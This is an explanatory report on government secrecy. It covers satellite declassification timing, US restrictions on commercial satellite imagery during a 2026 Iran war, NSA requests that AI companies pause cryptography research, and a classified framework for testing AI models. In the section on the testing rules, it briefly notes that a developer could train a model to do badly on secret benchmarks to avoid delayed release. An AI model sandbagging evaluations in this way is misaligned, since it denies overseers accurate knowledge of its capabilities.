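The NRO received a second request for QUILL's records in 2009. Betty Sapp, its principal deputy director, concluded that it would be "extremely difficult to argue" that disclosure would do harm. She cited the satellite's age, the 2008 admission, and the Air Force's earlier declassification of the radar, which had not mentioned QUILL. Her advisers had told her that the NRO could not legally keep the secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Declassification of QUILL as a Radar Imager*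 (2009) disclosed only that QUILL was a radar imager. It was released that November, and the NRO published histories of the programme in July 2012.

The two requests had different results because of what the government had admitted in between. Each admission removed a reason to refuse the next disclosure, as officials in the 1970s had expected. But the process took ten years, and the satellite had been out of use for decades.

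### What set the timing

The next table shows how many years passed between the end of each programme and its declassification. Most of the dates are Richelson's. He gives QUILL's delay as 38 years, but his own dates are 48 years apart.

| Programme or camera | What it collected | Ended | Declassified | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANYARD | Photographs | 1963 | 1995 | 32 |
| ARGON | Mapping photographs | 1964 | 1995 | 31 |
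| CORONA | Photographs | 1972 | 1995 | 23 |
| GRAB | Radar signals | 1962 | 1998 | 36 |
| KH-7 | Photographs | 1967 | 2002 | 35 |
| KH-9 mapping camera | Mapping photographs | 1980 | 2002 | 22 |
| POPPY | Radar signals | 1977 | 2005 | 28 |
| GAMBIT | Photographs | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| HEXAGON | Photographs | 1986 | 2011 | 25 |
| QUILL | Radar images | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |

Every programme in the table had ended at least 22 years before its release, so obsolescence looks close to a requirement for release. But it does not explain the timing, because QUILL was obsolete almost at once and still had the longest delay. The shortest delay was for the KH-9's mapping camera, which flew until 1980.

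Anniversaries explain the release dates better than commercial imagery does. Officials declassified GRAB for one anniversary, and GAMBIT and HEXAGON for another in 2011. An anniversary gave them a deadline and a reason to spend time on old files, but it could not overcome a serious objection. The CIA and the Air Force both turned fifty in 1997, yet the photographs Hall wanted stayed secret.

A request from the public led to QUILL's release, but only after earlier disclosures had weakened the NRO's grounds for refusing. Diplomatic concerns mostly worked against release. They kept back the pictures of Israel and made the State Department cautious about the KH-9. Commercial imagery had its clearest effect on the State Department, because the calm reaction to Ikonos made officials there less worried about old photographs.

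### Still secret

All the photographic satellites in these tables returned their pictures on film. The KH-11 sent its pictures down electronically, and the NRO has still not declassified that programme the way it declassified CORONA, GAMBIT and HEXAGON. Satellites descended from the KH-11 are still in use, so the agency has a reason for secrecy that commercial imagery does not remove.

Information about signals satellites has also been released slowly. *Stars in the sky* (Day, 2025) describes a series of suitcase-sized satellites that the NRO first launched alongside larger ones in 1963 and kept flying, under various names, for more than 40 years. Their managers had been told to avoid names that hinted at the mission, so they used the names of film actresses. URSALA, RAQUEL and FARRAH tracked radars for the armed forces. The NRO released much of what is publicly known about the series in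 early 2025.

The NRO declassified JUMPSEAT, a series of larger signals satellites, soon afterwards. It had launched eight of them between 1971 and 1987, one unsuccessfully, and retired the last in 2006. The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026) dates the declassification memo to 4 December 2025, 19 years after the system left service and 54 years after its first launch. The NRO announced the declassification the following month in *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026).

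Leaks and press reports had revealed JUMPSEAT's existence long before the NRO declassified it, as Clark (2026) notes in *US spy satellite agency declassifies high-flying Cold War listening post*. The NRO added pictures of the satellites and an official account of their purpose and development, but it left out a good deal. According to Scientific American's *U.S. quietly declassifies cold war–era ‘JUMPSEAT’ surveillance satellites*, it was unclear what exactly the satellites had monitored.

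The NRO's current satellites are still subject to the policy it adopted in 1996. On 5 December 2026, SpaceX launched another group of them from California. Dinner (2026) was able to report the launch and publish photographs of the rocket in *SpaceX launches classified spy satellites from California for US National Reconnaissance Office*, but the satellites were classified.

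## How does the government restrict commercial satellite images?

The American government restricts commercial images through the licences that satellite companies need, and through its position as their biggest customer. It can order a company to stop selling pictures of a place, but it has never formally used this power. During the 2026 war with Iran, it asked companies to withhold pictures instead, and Planet Labs, one of the largest, stopped releasing most new images of Iran and neighbouring countries.

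### From secrets to licences

Classification does little to stop a company from selling its own photograph of an airbase, because the government does not usually own, control or commission the photograph. So when companies began to sell detailed pictures, the government needed another way to restrict them.

*Blind Spots* (2026), the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s account of the Iran restrictions, explains how the government uses licences to restrict commercial satellite images. Since 1992, every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A condition of the licence, known as shutter control, lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons. American courts rarely allow the government to stop a newspaper from publishing something, but a shutter control order largely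 avoids that problem because it goes to the satellite company.

President Clinton's 1994 directive made licences easier to get, but it also spelled out the government's power to restrict images. The commerce secretary could limit what a company collected or sold whenever the defense secretary or the secretary of state thought national security or foreign policy was at risk.

### How sharp a picture a company may sell

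For years the licences also limited how sharp the images sold could be. GeoEye-1, an American satellite launched in 2008, took images with pixels of 0.41 metres, but its owner had to coarsen them to half a metre before selling them to ordinary customers. In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell images with pixels as small as 0.25 metres, starting six months after its new satellite, WorldView-3, went into service. The public could buy WorldView-3's sharpest images from early 2015.

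The Commerce Department rewrote its rules in 2020. According to CJR, the department narrowed the government's powers and acknowledged that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data. It also promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

The 2020 rule puts each satellite system in one of three tiers, depending on who else sells similar images:

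- If foreign companies do, the American operator faces few conditions and is not subject to shutter control.
- If only other American companies do, shutter control applies.
- If nobody does, the government can add further temporary limits.

In 2023 it lifted many of the temporary limits, including some on the sharpness of radar images.

The first tier follows the same reasoning as the popular account of CORONA, that there is no point in withholding what people can get elsewhere. Officials had accepted this argument for commercial images, at least formally, six years before the Iran war.

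Congress set a separate limit for Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, the provision of the defence authorisation act for 1997 that kept the KH-7 photographs of Israel secret, also applies to commercial licences. Companies may not sell images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website, reports that the limit began at two metres and later moved to 0.4 metres. Although the law tied the limit to the market, officials changed it only in 2020, about eight years after half-metre images from France's Pléiades satellites went on sale.

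### Buying the pictures

The government can also keep images from the public by buying them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time over the country on Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in detail. KeepTrack calls this "buy-to-deny". The arrangement lasted about two months and cost roughly $2 million a month.

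Buying the images had advantages over shutter control, since the Pentagon did not have to justify an order or defend it in court, and the company got paid. But it only worked because there was just one satellite whose images the Pentagon had to buy. By 2026 Planet Labs alone had more than 200 satellites in orbit, and companies in Europe and Asia were selling detailed pictures too.

### The 2026 restrictions

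The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and American bases in the Gulf states. For the first week, reporters could follow much of the fighting in satellite images. On 2 March CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Many of the pictures in the press came from Planet, whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than those of any other company.

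Planet restricted its images in three steps. On 6 March it told customers it would hold back new pictures of the Gulf states for 96 hours. AFP (2026), a Planet customer, reported that the images were normally available almost immediately. A few days later Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to nearby allied bases. Accounts of the date vary between 9 and 11 March, but Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) describes a notice dated 9 March.

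In the third step, on 4 April, Planet said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those it had taken since 9 March. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, that the company expected the policy to last until the war ended. Until then, Planet would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

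Its main American competitor, Vantor, formerly called Maxar, was less specific about what it was withholding. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Vantor limited who could order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating or where an enemy was attacking. In March it said it would not delay pictures of Iran for journalists in its news programme. It also said it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces.

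The military also tried to influence how companies described their pictures. The journalist Ken Klippenstein published leaked guidance in which the US Space Force told satellite operators to avoid phrases such as "Target destroyed" when describing damage to American bases. A company should write that "imagery shows the structure largely collapsed with debris covering the building footprint" rather than that a strike had successfully destroyed a facility. Klippenstein says the military issued the guidance as the bombing began on 28 February. He also dates Planet's first delay to that day, which would suggest close coordination, but Planet did not announce the delay until 6 March.

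#### After April

The restrictions loosened in the summer, though it is hard to tell by how much. On 5 July, *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), in the trade publication SatNews, reported that Planet had quietly rolled back the limits on its Middle East archive. Four days later, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Rudich, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* investigation that had found gaps in coverage far from Iran, in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

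Apollo Mapping resells images from several operators, so it gives a better idea of what customers could buy. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, posted on 6 October, said that for six months there had been zones, some in Europe and North America, where the company could not deliver detailed images. It added that the zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks as tensions eased.

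The restrictions had not ended. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* video of 11 November, which reported that restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The article includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so some images of the region were reaching the press. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), also citing the *Times*, still described the limits in the present tense. Companies had most likely reopened much of their archives but kept back the newest and most sensitive pictures.

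### Were the companies ordered or asked?

The government asked companies to withhold images. In March, Planet and Vantor both denied acting on any government's orders. Planet said that it had consulted experts inside and outside government but that the delay was its own decision. In April, Planet told customers by email that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the request went to fewer companies than Planet believed or Vantor defined contact narrowly. The Pentagon declined to comment.

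Satellite companies find it hard to refuse requests from the American government because it is the biggest customer for some of them. According to Rudich's summary, American defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some operators' revenue. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50% in 2025, faster than the rest of its business. The White House had also tried to cut the NRO's budget for commercial images only months before the war. Klippenstein quotes an unnamed source who said that almost everyone in the industry depends on government contracts, and that nobody wanted a fight after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

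This is good evidence that the companies had a reason to comply, but not that they complied for that reason. They may not have wanted to help anyone kill American soldiers. Vantor's case suggests that the dependence works more slowly. The company had kept pictures of American and allied forces from the press long before the war, and it says its policies have been consistent for years. A company that sells mainly to the military is likely to adopt the military's view of what is sensitive without being asked.

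Planet had also delayed images of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory. CJR calls the area and length of the 2026 restrictions unprecedented. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the only new thing in 2026 was that the public knew about the restrictions, but that underrates their scale.

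By asking, the government also got more than it could easily have ordered. A formal order would have had to cover the smallest area for the shortest time, but Planet's hold covered several countries indefinitely. The government may have had no power to order a hold for any satellites in the first tier of the 2020 rule. A voluntary hold also leaves journalists with no order to challenge in court.

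### The case for restriction

Iran's attacks on American bases did serious damage. *The Space Review* lists missile-defence radars in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates among the targets, along with satellite communications terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. On 27 March an attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged an E-3, a large radar plane that directs other aircraft, and several refuelling planes. The *Washington Post* later counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

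Iran could have found most of these structures in old pictures, because buildings don't move. The best argument for a short delay is that aircraft do move, so an attacker needs to know where they have parked recently. After a strike, an attacker also wants to know what it hit and whether to fire again, and pictures stay useful for that longer than they do for locating aircraft.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made the argument in a letter to the Pentagon in April. He was concerned about MizarVision, a Chinese company that had published labelled pictures of American aircraft at a base in the region. He concluded that Airbus, the European aerospace company, was the most plausible source, according to the House Select Committee on China's summary of the letter, *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to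 China* (2026).

The committee's staff had tracked four Airbus satellites over 48 hours. They treated any moment as a plausible opportunity to take the picture if a satellite was in a position to see the area, its camera could point there and there was enough daylight.

The analysis shows that Airbus could have taken the pictures, not that it did. The summary does not mention running the same tests on other companies' satellites, some of which might also have passed. Airbus denied the allegations and told Defense One that the letter contained many inaccuracies, as reported in *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos*.

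The dates also weaken the letter as an argument for what Planet did. Moolenaar wrote that Airbus had probably supplied the pictures days before the war began, and according to Defense One he meant the strike on 27 March. Iran could have learned from month-old pictures which aircraft used the base and where they usually parked. But a 14-day delay would have ended before the strike, so it would not have kept them from Iran. Moolenaar nevertheless urged Airbus to follow the American companies that had stopped releasing images of the region.

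### The case against

On 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes how reporters at several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the building, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk missile. News reports later said that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

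Planet took some of those pictures before its first delay. If the strike had come two weeks later, reporters would have had to wait for them, and after 4 April they might not have got them at all. Benjamin Strick, who investigates such cases from public sources, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because people are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat told GIJN that his group could still investigate without recent images, but would have to be more cautious about its findings until it could confirm them.

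The restrictions also affected people who were not reporting on American strikes. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the November *Times* video, features Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who monitors conflicts with satellite images. As Abdel-Ghani summarises it, the video describes a tool for tracking destruction in Gaza that combines free European images with sharper American ones. Without the American images, researchers have trouble telling what kind of building a strike destroyed or what weapon was used. The video also warns about the restrictions' effect on efforts to monitor Iran's nuclear programme and judge what refugees need.

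Some critics think the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not get commercial pictures for targeting, but told CJR that a two-week delay already dealt with that problem. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with what earlier pictures had revealed, including the dead schoolgirls and the dead American soldiers.

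Lair may be right, but he called his explanation a guess, and no document has emerged that gives the government's reasons. The government may also have wanted a longer hold to keep Iran from assessing the damage its missiles did, which fits the Space Force's concern about how companies described the damage to American bases. That motive is hard to separate from a wish to avoid embarrassment, because a picture of a wrecked radar would show Iran that its missile worked and American voters that the base was badly defended. The rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment does not apply, because a request to a company is not classification.

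### Did it work?

The restrictions probably did little to keep Iran from seeing American bases, because Iran had other sources. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. Iran acquired its own satellite from a Chinese firm in 2024, according to the *Financial Times*, and Ifri (2026), the French foreign policy institute, cites reporting that Iran used a Chinese satellite to target American bases. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for supplying Iran with images.

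More allegations followed in September. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) reported that American officials said Iran had obtained images of a base in Jordan before and after a deadly attack there. The officials did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Five days later, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russian images had also helped Iran. These claims come largely from American officials, who have an interest in blaming China and Russia. But the claims also weaken the case for restricting American companies, which gives them some credibility.

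The 27 March attack on Prince Sultan Air Base came three weeks after Planet first delayed its images and well into its 14-day delay. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told reporters in April that the rest of the world could now see the whole planet almost constantly. He said American forces had to learn to operate under those conditions, and did not present restrictions as a solution.

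The restrictions may still have made things harder for Iran. No other company photographs the whole region every day, and a commander who gets one picture a week will miss aircraft that come and go in between. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* similarly argues that neither Planet nor the United States has a monopoly on images, but that limiting access selectively can still have real consequences. If the hold did prevent an attack, the public would be unlikely to hear of it.

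The restrictions had a clearer effect on the public, though reporters found ways round them. Some bought pictures from Airbus, at a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Others used free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, the sharpest ordinary ones having ten-metre pixels, like SPOT's in 1986. Images at that resolution can show an oil slick or a flattened town, but not damage to a single radar.

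The *Washington Post* counted the damage to American bases mainly from pictures that Iran had released. Its reporters checked them against older Planet images and newer, coarser European ones, and found nothing to suggest that Iran had faked them. The older Planet images also showed ten damaged structures that Iran's did not. So the hold hid the damage from the American public only briefly, but it left American reporters relying mostly on Iran's pictures to find it.

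In *It probably will start a precedent* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, said the hold seemed to affect what Americans could understand about the war more than it affected the battlefield. The evidence since then mostly supports her. A government with its own satellites, or with friends who have them, can manage without Planet more easily than a newspaper or an aid group can.

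American companies may eventually lose business because of these restrictions. Kevin O'Connell, who has run the government's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily sell pictures of the same places. After the United States suspended Ukraine's access to its commercial images in 2025, Vantor and others saw more interest from governments that wanted satellites under their own control. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to build a satellite for journalists and aid workers and run it from a country outside American jurisdiction, but it still needs a host country and funding.

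### The 2027 intelligence bill

Congress may replace these informal requests with a legal requirement. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the annual bill that authorises intelligence spending, reached the House on 9 July as H.R. 9624, and the House Intelligence Committee approved it behind closed doors on 20 July. According to the committee's summary (House Intelligence Committee, 2026), the bill would enforce restrictions on satellite companies under government contract to stop them from giving the public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security".

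The restriction would apply through companies' contracts rather than through the licences that every American operator needs. This may make little difference in practice, because nearly all the companies with the sharpest and most frequent pictures have such contracts. The restriction would also make explicit the pressure that Planet and Vantor already faced as suppliers. *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*, an article in the space industry newsletter Payload, concluded that the proposal would end the companies' ability to regulate themselves.

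According to later accounts of the *Times*'s reporting, the committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draw up a plan to regulate the industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. The plan would determine who decides what is sensitive and how long a restriction can last.

The industry's public response was mild. Vantor told Payload it was reviewing the bill, and most other American operators did not reply. ICEYE, which sells radar images, hoped the bill would bring companies closer to the Defense Department and asked for a say in designing the oversight. The bill also encourages intelligence agencies to make more use of commercial images, which could benefit the companies.

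The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, goes through the Senate's version of the bill section by section and lists no restriction on satellite images. If both chambers pass their bills, negotiators will have to decide whether to keep the House provision. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the previous year's House bill included major changes to how agencies use public information, none of which made it into the final law. PolicySoup's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists H.R. 9624 as still in committee, though such listings can be out of date.

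## How is the US government trying to keep private AI work secret?

The US government tries to keep private AI work secret mostly by asking companies to cooperate. In the autumn of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked leading AI companies to pause research into breaking encryption. The government had similarly asked satellite companies that spring to withhold pictures of Iran. The government had to ask the AI companies because American secrecy law mainly covers the government's own information, and the companies own their research. It has much more power over its own rules for testing AI models, and has kept most of those rules from the public.

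### What the law covers

Ordinary classification does not cover most private research, just as it does not cover commercial satellite pictures, because the government neither commissioned the work nor controls it. "Control" here means the authority of the agency where the information originated to regulate access to it, so the government does not control a discovery just because it knows about it and wants it kept quiet. If researchers at a private company find a better way to train a model, with the company's money and without government help, no official can classify the method.

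Private work can still become classified without any new law. When a company does research under a classified contract, it is producing information for the government, which can classify it. If an agency shows a company's researchers classified material, any work of theirs that repeats or restates it is classified too. A company that accepts the government's money or secrets can therefore lose control of part of its research.

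Three other laws reach private work more directly.

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data, and the government reads it as covering even a private citizen's own ideas. People call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

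Courts have barely tested that reading. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

AI research in general falls outside the definition, so officials could hardly use the act to control the field. A model that could give someone a working weapon design is a harder case, because its weights (the trained numbers that determine what it does) would in some sense contain restricted data. Officials might try to use the act to restrict that one model.

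Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and an inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An AI company can avoid the system by not applying for a patent. Companies usually protect their weights and training methods as trade secrets anyway, so the act would not cover most of the important AI work.

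Export controls are the best fit for AI. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed technology abroad. It also treats releasing the technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so controls on a model's weights could stop a company's foreign staff from working with them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

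That rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and export controls generally don't cover published information. Such controls can slow the spread of something a company keeps private, but they don't require the company to keep it private.

| Legal tool | Could it cover AI methods? | Could it cover model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Only if the government owns, commissions or controls the work | Same condition |
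| Restricted data | Only for nuclear subjects | Possibly, if the model can reveal weapon designs |
| Invention secrecy order | Only if the company applies for a patent | Unlikely |
| Export controls | Yes, if the government lists them and nobody has published them | Yes, on the same conditions |

Congress could write a broader law that creates a category like restricted data for AI. The law would have to survive challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press.

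### The pause in codebreaking research

The NSA's requests concern cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. Much internet encryption relies on problems with no known quick solution. Anyone who found one could read private messages or forge digital signatures.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

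The companies did not say which systems were affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used kinds.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an exclusive for the news site Axios, the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum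 encryption.

By then the NSA had also asked the companies to halt the research. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei also reported the request, but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

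The Reuters account is a day newer and gives dates for two of the companies, so it is probably more reliable. But no company has confirmed it. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred reporters to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. The statement defends the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This may be as close as the two companies wanted to come to objecting in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

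The NSA may have meant the pause as a step towards a different arrangement. According to a *New York Times* story summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted each company to confine further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. If the agency then paid for the team's research or shared secrets with it, ordinary classification could start to apply to the results. Consistent with this, one of Reuters' sources described a fear that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

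Much of the secrecy comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders can't tell which details the companies would have withheld without government involvement.

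### What is in force and what is only proposed

The NSA has sent the companies proposed rules, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking finding. Companies would also have to limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

| Measure | Status on 7 December 2026 |
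|---|---|
| Companies withhold their methods and findings | In force, by the companies' own choice |
| Companies pause cryptography research | Reportedly in force, at the NSA's request |
| Companies stop their models from helping to attack encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards; the NSA is considering a rule |
| The NSA sees significant findings first | Under discussion, though companies have already reported some voluntarily |
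| Researchers need security clearances | Under discussion |

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography.

The clearance proposal would be the biggest change. A clearance normally gives someone access to the government's secrets, and the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. None of the laws described above clearly lets the NSA demand one from a mathematician who works on a company's own ideas. The agency could ask companies to agree to clearances, or make them a condition of working together. Geo News notes that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when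 the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. Foreign experts at these companies would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. The flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and users can replace a weak system only once they know it is weak. The NSA's worry about theft is a reasonable reply, because a thief could use a written-up attack long before everyone has changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish changing theirs until the first half of 2027, even after bringing the date forward by years.

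The disagreement is partly about how far research into a weakness should go. Castro's argument is strongest for finding a weakness in a system, since a warning can be short and reveal little about the method, while the theft argument is strongest for developing that weakness into a practical attack. A rule that separated the two steps would address some of both concerns, but researchers often have to build part of an attack to confirm that a weakness is real.

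### The unpublished rules for testing models

The government has also kept its own rules secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which AI companies would let the government examine powerful new models before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form and says the NSA administers its classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity.

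Under the order, developers are to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury points out.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its AI framework, but did not publish it. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the government had classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. The framework itself is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

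The government has good reasons to hide the tests. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would delay its release. The questions might also show foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA considers possible. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't see the procedure, such as how a company submits a model or what happens if officials object to it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

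Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Hale (2026) covered the lawsuit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. The group gave copies to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

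The government can withhold even the unclassified records, since the act also exempts internal deliberations and companies' confidential business information, among other things.

The framework may also be less voluntary than the order implies. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models," but he did not name the models or say what authority officials had used. He compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though he thought its involvement was good policy. If he is right about the rejections, the government is deciding which AI models people may use under rules that hardly anyone can read.

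Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller developers complain that this puts them at a disadvantage, because companies that have seen the draft can plan their releases around the rules.

A Chinese laboratory might rediscover a codebreaking method that an American company is hiding, but no research would reveal the thresholds in these rules, because officials in Washington chose them. The rules could therefore stay secret for as long as the companies and officials who have read them keep quiet, however fast private AI work advances.

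### Public-key cryptography

The closest earlier case also involved cryptography. GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, made one of the most important discoveries in the field and kept it secret. American academics later made the same discovery, and the NSA tried to influence what they published.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. That was a serious problem for an army with thousands of radios, and it would have made shopping on the internet impractical. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that a shared key was unnecessary in principle. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician there, found a practical method in 1973. The version now called RSA is very similar, and works like this with unrealistically small numbers:

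- The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. Their product, 33, is public, and so is a second number, 3, which tells senders what power to use.
- To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
- The recipient has a private number, 7. Dividing 31<sup>7</sup> by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the message.

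The private number comes from the two primes, 3 and 11. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private number is 7, because multiplying it by the public number, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work this out. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, though, nobody has published a way to split their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A mathematical shortcut would break the system, which is why weaknesses of the kind Prince described would matter so much.

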